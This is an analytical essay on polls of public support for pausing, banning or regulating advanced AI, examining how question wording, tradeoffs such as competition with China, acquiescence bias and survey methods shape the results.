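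Australians also tend to choose a middle option when a poll offers one. In the January 2026 survey for the Safe AI Campaign, 36% of 2,010 adults preferred strict rules "even if it slows innovation", 53% a balance between protection and innovation, and 5% minimal rules. When the pollster asked those who chose balance which way they leaned, roughly six in ten leaned towards strict rules, which brought the totals to 69% for strict rules and 22% for minimal ones. In the Resolve poll, which offered a slowdown as well as a pause, only 10% chose the pause.

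Polls that ask about a pause on its own measure how many people would accept one, while polls that offer several policies measure how many prefer a pause to the alternatives. If a government proposed a pause and there were no rival plan, two-thirds of voters might well support it, but an opponent could win over many of them by proposing binding standards. In a September 2026 CBS News poll, most Americans said they wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, which fits this pattern.

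### What may raise support

Advocacy groups could inflate support by choosing favourable questions, but which questions are favourable depends on the policy the group prefers. The Future of Life Institute asked people to rate a pause by itself and found 64% in favour. The AI Policy Institute presented a temporary ban alongside mandatory standards and concluded that voters wanted standards. Both findings can be accurate because the polls asked different questions.

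Sponsorship alone explains little of the variation in support for pauses. Verasight's poll had no advocacy sponsor, yet its 67% falls between the Future of Life and Data for Progress figures, which are four points apart. Politico's poll had no advocacy sponsor either, but its figure is 19 points below Verasight's.

The University of Maryland, which wasn't campaigning for a ban, gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty to ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against it convincing, while 74% to 81% found the arguments for it convincing. After considering both sides, 74% supported the treaty. I wouldn't expect as large a majority for a general pause on advanced AI, because a ban on autonomous weapons covers much less and wouldn't deprive anyone of new medicines.

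Mentioning experts may help a proposal in another way. Verasight's question began "Some experts have proposed" and didn't mention the experts who oppose a pause. People who had never thought about a pause may have inferred that informed people take it seriously. Everyone in the poll saw the phrase, so its effect is unknown. Even if it added ten points, 57% would still have favoured the pause without it.

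The words "until proven safe" put a tolerance standard inside the policy question. The question doesn't put a number on "safe", so each respondent has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The 64% who support the pause therefore include people who think current methods are nearly good enough and expect a short pause, as well as people who insist on a risk of one in a billion and are supporting what may amount to a permanent ban. Opposing such a pause is also awkward, because it seems to mean letting companies go ahead before anyone has shown that the technology is safe.

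The other pauses had easier conditions to meet. Congress could end Verasight's pause by passing stronger regulations, and a regulator could end the Sanders–Casar bill's pause by writing rules, even if the risk remained well above what most people would tolerate. Those two pauses got 67% and 68% support, slightly more than the pause "until proven safe". The polls differed in too many other ways to conclude that this phrase has no effect, but a pause can evidently win a majority without it.

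Its effect may be stronger in agree-or-disagree questions. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. That is nearly the same policy as the ban that 63% chose over no regulation. The 82% question covered only AI smarter than humans, not all AI "more powerful than today's", and people tend to agree with statements in general. But much of the statement's appeal may be that it sounds prudent.

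### Movement since 2023

In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey of Americans, 69% supported a six-month pause and 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development. When asked instead whether they opposed such regulation, 37% said they did. The survey also found that 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train it. In an August 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down.

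Later polls show no sign that support for pauses or bans has grown since then. The highest later figure for a pause is the 68% for the Sanders–Casar bill, and Bryson Gillette's 58% against superintelligence is below the 63% who supported a ban in 2023. Public Citizen cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that development needs to slow. The questions are worded too differently for a fall of a few points to mean anything. Still, one might have expected a visible rise in support after three years of much more capable systems and much louder warnings.

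Support for regulation in general has grown. YouGov found in September 2024 that 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, 15 points more than a year earlier. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who said the government wasn't doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. The share who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68% between early spring and summer 2026, a change small enough to be chance. In Australia, support for strict rules rose from 28% to 36% in five months.

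Concern about the pace of AI development has also grown a little. In 2023, 49% told the Sentience Institute that development was too fast, 30% that it was fine and 19% that they weren't sure. Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57% saying "too fast" in March 2026, and the AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times found 64% that autumn. But the share who were unsure also shrank. Among people with an opinion, 60% said "too fast" in 2023, 67% in March 2026 and 65% that autumn. Much of the apparent 15-point rise may therefore come from people who had no view before, or from polls that made it harder to answer "not sure".

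These trends may mean that most people who could be persuaded to accept a pause had already accepted it by 2023, when the idea was new and endorsing it required no sacrifice. Since then, the change has been in how many people think the government is failing to act.

### How far a pause falls short of the demand for safety

A rough American counterpart to SARA's 94% is a September 2025 Gallup survey, cited by Public Citizen, in which 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Support was lower in the American polls from 2025 and 2026 that asked about a pause by name, ranging from 48% to 68%. That is 29 to 49 points below the Gallup figure and 26 to 46 points below SARA's, though the comparison with SARA is also between different countries.

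Comparing answers from the same people gives a better measure of the gap between concern about AI risk and support for a pause or ban. In Politico's poll, 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and 48% wanted a pause. So at least 15% of adults saw such a risk but did not choose a pause, about a quarter of everyone who saw it. If everyone in the AI Policy Institute survey answered both questions, at least 48% of voters agreed that companies should wait to build AI smarter than humans until it can be controlled, but chose standards over a temporary ban.

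These voters could prefer standards to a ban and still have a very low tolerance for catastrophe, if they took the AI Policy Institute's description of the standards at face value. The institute said the standards would require guardrails to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.

But the question was worded as if developers can build such guardrails. The think tank's own report notes that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an open problem. If no company could meet the standard, strict enforcement would keep new systems off the market, which is close to the ban that voters had turned down. A choice between "standards" and "ban" doesn't show whether those voters would then insist on the standard or ask for a looser one, and that decision would test their intolerance of risk.

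## Polls that name a cost of slowing AI down

Most American polls on pauses and bans don't mention what the country might give up. A few questions include a drawback, usually slower innovation or a lost lead over China. When asked to choose between caution and speed, about eight in ten voters still choose caution. Opinion is more divided when respondents are told that slowing down could leave the US behind.

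### Slower, but faster than China

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September 2026 (margin of error ±2.5 points). Most wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop completely. Most also thought the US needed to develop AI to be competitive, and to do so faster than China. More people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

Since majorities of the same sample want AI to slow down and want the US to outpace China, some people must want both. These views can be consistent, because the US could slow down and still outpace China if China slowed too. If China kept its current pace, the US could do both only if it was already moving faster, and only if it slowed by less than the difference.

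Few Americans seem to think the US has a large lead over China in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 36% said China was more advanced and 12% said the US was. Another 18% said the two were about equally advanced, and 33% weren't sure.

CBS News attributes the lack of support for a complete stop to people feeling a need to compete and hoping for medical and scientific breakthroughs. Both reasons are plausible, but people may also find AI useful. More workers in the poll expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder, even though they tended to think it would reduce the number of jobs overall.

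### Forced choices and separate ratings

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether they preferred a careful approach to AI to manage potential risks to the US or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose rapid advancement. Women, Democrats and voters under 30 were more likely to choose the careful approach than men, Republicans and voters aged 65 and over, but a majority of every group chose it.

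Fox News (2026) offered a different choice in May 2026 and got almost the same result. Of the 1,002 registered voters it asked what AI regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose promoting innovation. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from mid-September, let people say they weren't sure and found a similar split, with 76% prioritising safety, 12% prioritising innovation, and 11% unsure.

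More Americans seem to care a lot about beating China than the fifth these results might suggest. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% considered it extremely (22%) or very (21%) important for the US to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. The AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times also asked for separate ratings, and slightly fewer than half called competing with China highly important.

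Answers to the two kinds of question are compatible if people can want both safety and a lead in AI. Someone who cares a great deal about leading, and slightly more about avoiding AI's dangers, has to choose the careful approach in Fox's question. Fox then counts them with people who don't care about China at all. Pew's question lets the same person say that leading is extremely important, but it doesn't measure what they would give up for it.

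If 43% of the voters in Fox's December poll valued leadership highly, as in Pew's survey, then at least 23% of the voters both valued it highly and chose the careful approach. That is more than half of those who valued leadership highly. The estimate is rough because Pew surveyed all adults, six months later, but it shows how a large majority for caution can include many people who want to win the AI race.

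### How the question describes the price

Fox's careful option didn't say that the US would lose its lead. The alternative, speed "to stay ahead", implied that care had a downside, but voters could choose care and still hope that the US would come first. Similarly, voters choosing between protecting the public and promoting innovation could prioritize protection and still expect plenty of innovation.

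This may be why these questions hardly reduce support for caution. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans backed independent safety standards for AI companies at the end of September 2026, in a question that mentioned no drawback. Support in the forced-choice questions was 76% to 80%. It would probably have fallen further if respondents had believed that caution meant falling behind or doing without new technology.

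Politico's September 2026 poll stated the tradeoff more openly. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary that Americans were "split" on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity. In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. The word "potentially" still leaves respondents to guess how likely the US is to fall behind, and by how much, but they can no longer assume that slowing down has no downside.

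The contrast with Fox's 80% suggests that many Americans who prefer caution would reconsider if they expected the US to lose its lead as a result. This doesn't show that they would tolerate a high risk of extinction, since they may doubt that a US slowdown alone would reduce that risk.

Australian evidence also shows how much support for regulation depends on the way its drawbacks are described. The Minderoo Foundation's *AI* (2025) reported on six focus groups whose members scored three approaches to regulation out of ten. The strict option limited risks "even if it slows down innovation", the balanced one offered clear rules while still allowing innovation, and the minimal one left matters to the market unless problems arose. Participants clearly favoured the balanced option, though most had little idea what it would look like in practice.

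Only the strict option came with a stated sacrifice, while the balanced one promised both protection and innovation. In the foundation's accompanying survey of 2,004 adults, 81% agreed that AI should be proven safe and ethical, and 58% agreed that it was essential for competition, so at least 39% agreed with both. People who hold both views have good reason to choose the balanced option, but their choice doesn't show which view they would keep if they had to drop one.

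### Losing to China and losing innovation worry different people

When Fox asked voters to choose between protecting the public and encouraging innovation, 88% of those aged 65 and over chose protection, compared with 66% of those under 30. Younger voters were the more cautious group in December, when the alternative was a lead over countries like China, though the gap may have been small. This reversal fits Pew's finding that leading the world in AI was extremely or very important to 56% of people aged 65 and over, but only 26% of those under 30.

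Older Americans thus seem willing to give up innovation but reluctant to let China win the AI race, while younger Americans care less about the race and more about what the technology might bring them. A politician arguing against a pause would need to warn older voters about China and tell younger voters about the inventions they would miss.

The parties also differ more over China than over innovation. In Fox's May poll, 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats put protecting the public ahead of innovation. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered American leadership highly important. Mentioning China in a question therefore probably reduces Republican support for a pause more than mentioning slower innovation does.

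Medical progress is the benefit that the fewest people dismiss. In the Future of Life survey by Bryson Gillette, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 60% said the same about competing with other countries. Since 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 47% of adults must have accepted the medical argument and still supported the pause. For the competition argument, the minimum is 24%.

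But respondents to the pause question weren't told that a pause would delay any cures. Some may have expected a short pause, or assumed that work on medical AI would continue. Such assumptions were harder to make with SARA's benefit question, and half of Australians still refused the risk.

### How near-zero tolerance can lead to opposing a national pause

A person who tolerates almost no risk can argue that an American pause would leave the danger in place, because other countries would build the same systems. The strength of this argument depends on how likely those countries are to keep building and how dangerous their systems would be.

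Suppose that whoever builds advanced AI first determines the risk, and that the US would be first if it didn't pause. Let s be the chance of catastrophe if the US is first, r the chance if a rival is first, and q the chance that a rival builds the technology during an American pause. Without the pause the risk is s, and with it the risk is q × r. The pause reduces the risk if

q × r < s.

The table gives the risk that would remain during a pause if s is 3%.

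| Chance that a rival builds it anyway | Rival as dangerous as the US | Rival twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.06% |

Someone who would tolerate no more than a 0.1% risk would accept the risk that remains after a national pause only in the bottom row, where other countries almost certainly stop too. But in most of the table, a pause would still be better than no pause. If a rival is as dangerous as the US, a US pause reduces the risk somewhat even when there is a 90% chance that the rival carries on.

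The argument that China would carry on developing AI is therefore enough by itself to justify opposing the pause only for people who are almost sure that China would do so, or who think Chinese systems would be considerably more dangerous than American ones. Others who use the argument must also have another reason to oppose the pause, such as the loss of military or economic power.

People who expect China to win anyway have a different reason to doubt an American pause. They think China is more likely to build the dangerous system first, so stopping American work would do little to prevent it. The 36% in Pew's poll who think China is more advanced could reason this way.

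People who fear misuse of AI may see an American lead as protection. In the CBS News poll, more people worried about humans using AI models to harm others than about the models acting on their own. Someone who most fears a hostile government using AI against their country could see slowing down at home as dangerous. They would then oppose a pause out of the same caution that leads them to reject a 1% risk.

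An advocate of pausing could reply that r isn't fixed. American researchers might use the time to develop safety methods that other countries would adopt, which would lower the risk even if China never stopped. China might also be less inclined to hurry if the US weren't racing it. None of these polls measures whether the public believes either claim.

### Beliefs about China, and cooperation

In Pew's survey, 43% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans thought China was more advanced, as did 41% of women and 31% of men. Democrats and women were also more likely than Republicans and men to choose care over speed in Fox's December poll. If people opposed restrictions mainly because they thought China was too far ahead for an American pause to matter, Democrats and women should have been less cautious than Republicans and men.

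The importance people attach to leading fits the pattern better. It was higher among Republicans than Democrats, and among men (50%) than women (36%). Much of the resistance pollsters find when they mention China may therefore come from people who want their country to win, whatever they think a pause would do to the risk. But these are differences between large groups, and someone can think China is ahead without thinking it would ignore an American pause.

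Perceived risk may explain some of the political divide too. The Blaze reports that in Politico's poll, 61% of 2024 voters on the right saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 72% on the left. That 11-point difference could account for most of the 14-point gap in support for a pause, even if both sides give China the same weight.

Fox's May poll asked whether the US should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, and voters were evenly divided, at 51% to 49%. About six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, about six in ten Republicans preferred independence, and independents split 50–50. Voters were divided even though an international agreement should appeal to people who worry that rivals would continue if the US slowed down.

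At least 29% of voters must have wanted regulation to put protecting the public first and also wanted the US to act alone. Among Republicans the minimum is about 37%, or almost half of those who put protection first. This counts against the view that Republicans hesitate to restrict AI only because other countries wouldn't do the same. If that were their only objection, they would probably have favoured coordination more than Democrats did.

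But Fox's question is a weak test of support for a treaty. It didn't mention China or specify what countries would agree to, and a voter could choose independence because they wanted strict American rules without waiting for anyone else, or because they thought China would sign an agreement and break it. A specific proposal, the global ban on large data centres in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, got 64% support, more than coordination in general.

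When Bryson Gillette asked Americans who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, their top choices included international scientific organisations and national regulators. Someone could trust foreign scientists to judge whether a system is safe without trusting foreign governments to keep their promises.

### Inevitability

In the Bryson Gillette survey, 75% of adults expected someone to develop expert-level AI, and 15% expected something to prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. Half thought expert-level AI would arrive with minimal safeguards.

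If advanced AI is certain to arrive (q is 100% in the terms used above), a ban can't stop it, but a pause may still change when it arrives and how much researchers know by then about controlling it. A person who tolerates almost no risk might then prefer to put political effort into safer designs or preparing for the consequences, but could still want superhuman AI to come 20 years later.

Many people do seem to combine the two beliefs. Since 64% of adults wanted superhuman AI either never developed or delayed until it was safe, and 67% expected it to be developed, at least 31% must have held both views. All of them could be people who would wait for proof of safety, which is consistent with expecting development. Given these totals, the 30% who wanted nobody ever to develop it could all be people who expected it to be prevented or weren't sure.

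People who scored high on Bryson Gillette's test of AI knowledge were more likely than low scorers to expect superhuman AI (77% to 54%), and also more likely to want it delayed or never built. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a sense of inevitability made people give up on restriction. The choice of test questions may explain part of the high scorers' greater caution.

People who called themselves advanced or expert in AI differed from the high scorers on both counts. They were less likely than average to expect superhuman AI, at 59%, and more likely to support unrestricted development. So on both measures of knowledge, the group that saw superhuman AI as more inevitable also wanted more restraint. This is evidence against inevitability being a common reason to oppose a pause, though it may still persuade some people in each group.

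Almost everyone in Minderoo's Australian focus groups thought AI was moving far too fast, but some thought it was already too late to stop and that people should adapt and use it to their advantage. One participant said the time to regulate had been five years earlier. When the groups discussed a Danish proposal to give citizens copyright over their own faces and voices, some thought larger countries such as the US might have to act first. People who feel this way could reject a 1% risk of catastrophe in a survey and still oppose an Australian pause, because they don't believe Australia can change the outcome.

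## Tests of how firm the answers are

Support for slowing AI falls when a poll mentions China or offers a milder rule. People who change their answer may be weighing a real drawback, or they may have had no opinion about a pause until someone asked. An older finding from political science and another from psychology help tell these cases apart.

### Made-up answers and mismatched attitudes

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. The result would be 65% if 30% of people had a fixed opinion and the other 70% tossed a coin. Converse called the coin-toss answers non-attitudes, meaning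 answers that people make up on the spot because they have no prior opinion.

Few people have ever had to decide whether they want an AI pause, so non-attitudes are likely. If they are common, answers should change with the question's wording and answer scale, some people should agree with both a statement and its opposite, and people who know little about AI should answer least consistently.

Coin tosses can't produce a large majority, however. Let S be the share in favour among people who take a side, and k the share of them who hold a real opinion. If everyone else splits evenly, S can be at most k + (1 − k)/2, so

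k ≥ 2S − 1.

In Verasight's 2025 poll, 80% of those who took a side wanted a pause. If people without a real opinion split evenly between yes and no, at least 60% of those who took a side had a real opinion. On the same assumption, Politico's 61% implies a minimum of only 22%. Both minimums would be lower if wording such as "some experts have proposed" nudged people without an opinion towards yes.

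The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein reviewed studies of attitudes and behaviour in 1977 and found that an attitude predicts a specific choice poorly unless both concern the same action, object and time. In 1979, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard reported that women's attitude to birth control had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether they used the pill over the next two years. The correlation was 0.57 for their attitude to using the pill during those two years.

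Refusing to accept a 1% chance of catastrophe is an attitude toward an outcome rather than an action. By Ajzen and Fishbein's principle, it should predict support for slowing AI moderately well, support for regulation in general less well, and a vote in a particular election least well. So votes that don't reflect a strict view on risk don't show that the view was a non-attitude.

### The pause question in 2023

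Within weeks, the Future of Life Institute's open letter led pollsters to ask Americans about a pause. YouGov tried three versions of the question in early April 2023 and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports a poll of 2,444 adults for Rethink Priorities on 14 April, which found 51% in favour, 25% against, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know.

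One YouGov version said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Elsey and Moss wrote "some" instead and added that other technology leaders disagreed. They suggest that this more neutral wording may explain the lower support. The opposing view alone probably made little difference, because one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing statement and still found 60% in favour.

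Differences between samples may matter as much as question wording. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, repeated YouGov's pause question in the Sentience Institute survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports 69% support, which is 8 to 11 points above YouGov's figures. That gap is about as large as the one between YouGov and Rethink Priorities, even though the Sentience Institute survey used YouGov's question. The later survey used different panels of respondents and followed several more weeks of news about AI.

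Support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines varied even more. Monmouth University found 55% in favour and 41% against in January 2023. Three months later, Elsey and Moss used very similar wording and found 70% in favour and 21% against.

Answers about AI as a whole were even less stable. Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm. In Elsey and Moss's poll for Rethink Priorities, 48% expected more good and 31% expected more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile robots to mind. Elsey and Moss let respondents choose from more levels of good and harm.

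Wording, sampling and timing moved support for a pause or a regulator by 7 to 18 points, but supporters outnumbered opponents every time. Opinion on whether AI will do more good or more harm, however, did reverse. If policy views simply followed from a general opinion of AI, they should have reversed too. Many people evidently want AI supervised whether or not they expect it to turn out well.

### Perceived risk in words and in percentages

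Elsey and Moss also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years, with verbal answers that started at "not at all likely". In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The table includes a YouGov question from April that set no time limit.

| Poll (2023) | Period | Answers | Result |
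|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April | no limit | verbal | 44% "very" or "somewhat" likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 10 years | verbal | 9% "moderately likely" or more |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 50 years | verbal | 22% "moderately likely" or more |
| Rethink Priorities, June | 77 years, to 2100 | percentage | median 15%, mean 26%, commonest answer about 1% |

The June report says that 66% chose "not at all likely" in April, but doesn't specify whether this was for 10 years or 50. Someone who gives the median answer of 15% by 2100, and thinks the risk is the same every year, would put the risk at about 2% over 10 years and 10% over 50. They could reasonably describe 2% as "not at all likely", but hardly 10%.

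If the 66% refers to 10 years, the longer period asked about in June could explain much of the difference. If it refers to 50 years, the answer scale must have had a large effect. Either way, people seem to use "not at all likely" for risks above zero, since only 13% answered exactly 0% in June.

A sudden rise in fear between April and June is a poor explanation, because the share who worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all fell just four points, from 72% to 68%. But the June survey also asked about a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Respondents who read it first may have given higher percentages.

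Respondents don't seem to have hidden much fear out of embarrassment either. People who are reluctant to admit an unusual belief may still attribute it to others. In April, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who said they thought so themselves.

These results make it harder to compare the risk people perceive with the risk they would tolerate. When asked for a percentage, more than half of Americans put the chance of extinction well above the 1% that half of Australians would not accept, but the verbal answers suggest that most Americans may see no danger that calls for a pause. Rethink Priorities warns that people who give a percentage may not understand what it implies.

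People's answers about how much risk they would tolerate probably depend on the scale they are given. A whole-number scale from 0% to 100% doesn't include one in a million, so a respondent who would accept a risk of that size must choose either 0% or 1%. Respondents who see a list running from one in ten to one in a billion might give much stricter answers. A pollster could test this by randomly splitting a sample in half and giving each half a different scale.

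### Supporting and opposing the same regulation

Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, could inflate support in any agree-or-disagree poll. Researchers detect it by asking people about a statement and its opposite. The Sentience Institute's survey included "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support". Of those with an opinion, 71% agreed with the first and 37% with the second.

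The two shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% must have answered inconsistently by agreeing with both, assuming the same people had an opinion on each. The overlap could be as high as 37%.

A simple correction assumes that acquiescence bias raises agreement with both statements by the same amount. Let s be the percentage of people who really favour regulation that slows AI, and a the percentage points the bias adds to each statement. Then s + a = 71 and (100 − s) + a = 37, which gives a = 4 and s = 67. On this estimate, about two-thirds would still support such regulation without the bias.

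The average answers give a similar result. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean of 4.90 for the supporting statement and 3.40 for the opposing one, on a scale from 1 to 7. The two means would add up to 8 if the answers mirrored each other exactly. They add up to 8.30, so the bias toward agreeing is about 0.15 of a point per statement. Correcting for it lowers the supporting mean to 4.75, still well above the neutral point of 4.

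Some people may have agreed with both statements for other reasons, such as missing the word "oppose" or wanting to slow only some uses of AI, but most seem to have read the statements. Bullock and colleagues reversed the answers to the opposing statement and combined them with the answers to the supporting statement and to a third about public campaigns to slow AI. The three had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.77. Alpha measures how consistently people answer related questions, with 1 as the maximum. An alpha of 0.77 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5 between the answers, and random answers would have given an alpha near zero.

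A four-point acquiescence effect can't explain the largest differences between polls. The AI Policy Institute found 82% support for waiting until smarter-than-human AI can be controlled, but 63% support for a similar ban. Four points is only about a fifth of that gap.

### Choosing between whole proposals

A conjoint experiment avoids acquiescence because it has no statement to agree with. Respondents choose between two proposals whose features vary at random, and researchers calculate how much each feature raises a proposal's chance of being chosen. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

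Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety against AI harms. Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Before each set of three pairs, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

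Aiming at safety raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. Government authority and international rules each added about 3 points. The 12.5-point figure understates the effect of safety because both proposals had the same aim in three-sevenths of the pairs. To correct for this, the last column below shows the estimated share of choices that went to the safety proposal when only one of the two aimed at safety.

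| Country | Effect of a safety aim (points) | Chose safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | about 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | about 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | about 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | about 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | about 58% |
| India | 3.0 | about 53% |
| China | 1.3 | about 51% |

The effects in India and China are small enough to be due to chance. The American figure of 65% is well below the 80% who favored the careful approach in Fox News's December 2025 poll. Fox asked about that choice alone, while respondents here also had to weigh two other features.

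Inattention might also have lowered the figure. Only 57% of the Americans passed a check that told them to ignore a question about news sources and select "Radio" and "TikTok". If everyone who failed chose proposals at random, those who passed must have chosen safety about 76% of the time, close to Fox's result. But Lundgren and Tallberg found only slightly stronger preferences among people who passed, so many who failed must have been paying some attention.

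People chose the first proposal on the screen 55.8% of the time, 11.6 points more often than the second, which suggests that many choices were not strongly held and that some may not have reflected real opinions. Position mattered almost as much as whether a proposal aimed at safety. The order was random, so this effect does not bias the results.

The preference for government over company rules also seems to have formed partly during the survey. It was 4 points stronger in the second set of proposals than in the first, and 3 points stronger in the third. Since it averaged only about 3 points overall, it must have been close to zero in the first set. The preference for safety seems firmer. It didn't change significantly from set to set, and it was about as strong among people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly as among everyone else. The preference for government rules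 was clearer among those who answered correctly.

### Whether perceived risk predicts the choice

Before they saw any proposals, Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents rated AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Those who leaned toward risk preferred safety more strongly, as did those who found AI's consequences unpredictable or expected AI to affect them badly. Perceived risk made less difference to their views on who should regulate AI and at what level. Whether respondents leaned left or right politically had little effect on any of the three choices.

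Bullock and colleagues found that perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans on advanced AI. Both links remained strong after they controlled for demographics and for trust in governments, companies and AI. But perceived risk was almost unrelated to agreement that AI "requires regulation", with a correlation of 0.11.

Ajzen and Fishbein's principle explains part of this difference. Slowing AI is a direct response to the belief that it is dangerous, but "regulation" can also mean privacy rules or a legal framework that businesses want. People who see AI mainly as an opportunity can easily support those. Chinese respondents, for example, were the most optimistic about AI and gave regulation the highest average support, at 5.59 out of 7.

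The two studies also measured risk differently. Bullock and colleagues asked people to agree or disagree with statements about both harm and policy, so a person who tends to agree with statements would score high on both, which would inflate the correlations between the harm and policy answers. The other study's opportunity-to-risk scale doesn't have that problem.

People with no opinion may have lowered the 0.11 correlation. People at the midpoint of the opportunity-to-risk scale supported regulation less than people on either side. After adjustment for other characteristics, their support was 0.21 points lower than that of people who saw AI as an opportunity, whose support was 0.63 points lower than that of people who saw it as a risk. Some people at the midpoint probably had no opinion and chose the middle answer to both questions.

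Neither study measured what probability of catastrophe people would accept. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals didn't include a pause, and "AI harms" in the workplace or policing could mean unfair dismissal or wrongful arrest. Their experiment is evidence of a real preference for caution in five of the seven countries, but it doesn't show that the preference comes from fear of extinction.

### One evening at Harvard

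New arguments should move people without a settled opinion more than people who have one. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the danger of superintelligence. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

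About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose much less, from about 51% to 57%, because most people didn't change their answer. Twenty-nine raised their estimate and six lowered it.

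People who knew less about the topic changed more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Newcomers may have held their estimates weakly, but hearing a good argument for the first time is also a good reason to update. Confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among those who had heard only a little.

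The audience was far from typical, since they had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Half of them didn't complete both surveys. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterward. By comparison, 70% of US voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 YouGov poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

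Although the survey was anonymous, some attendees may have given higher estimates because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear. The two people on stage also wrote the paper. Nobody repeated the survey weeks later, so it is unclear whether the change lasted. It is also unclear whether newcomers would have moved just as far the other way if a sceptic had given the main talk.

The closest the survey came to asking about policy was its question on global priority, and agreement with that statement didn't depend on a very high estimate of the risk. Before the talk, 93% agreed and 57% put the probability at 40% or more, so at least 36% agreed while giving a lower estimate. Raising someone's estimate from 50% to 70% may therefore do little to change what they want governments to do.

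### Majorities that recur

Defenders of the polls can reply that noise wouldn't repeatedly produce majorities for caution. If people without opinions answer at random, their errors largely cancel out in a large sample, and what remains reflects those who have them. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defended public opinion on these grounds in *The Rational Public* (1992). From 2023 to 2026, support for a pause ranged from 48% to 69% across pollsters and always exceeded opposition.

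Random errors do cancel, as the reply says, but errors that push in the same direction don't. If every pollster describes a pause as something experts have proposed, or never mentions a drawback, repeating the question will repeat the bias. A majority that survives a change of method is therefore better evidence than one that recurs in similar questions. Support for caution has survived such changes. It was about 67% after the correction for acquiescence and 80% when Fox made voters choose between care and speed. It also appeared in the American conjoint choices, where respondents weren't asked to agree with a statement. These methods have different weaknesses, so it's unlikely that they all produced the same false result.

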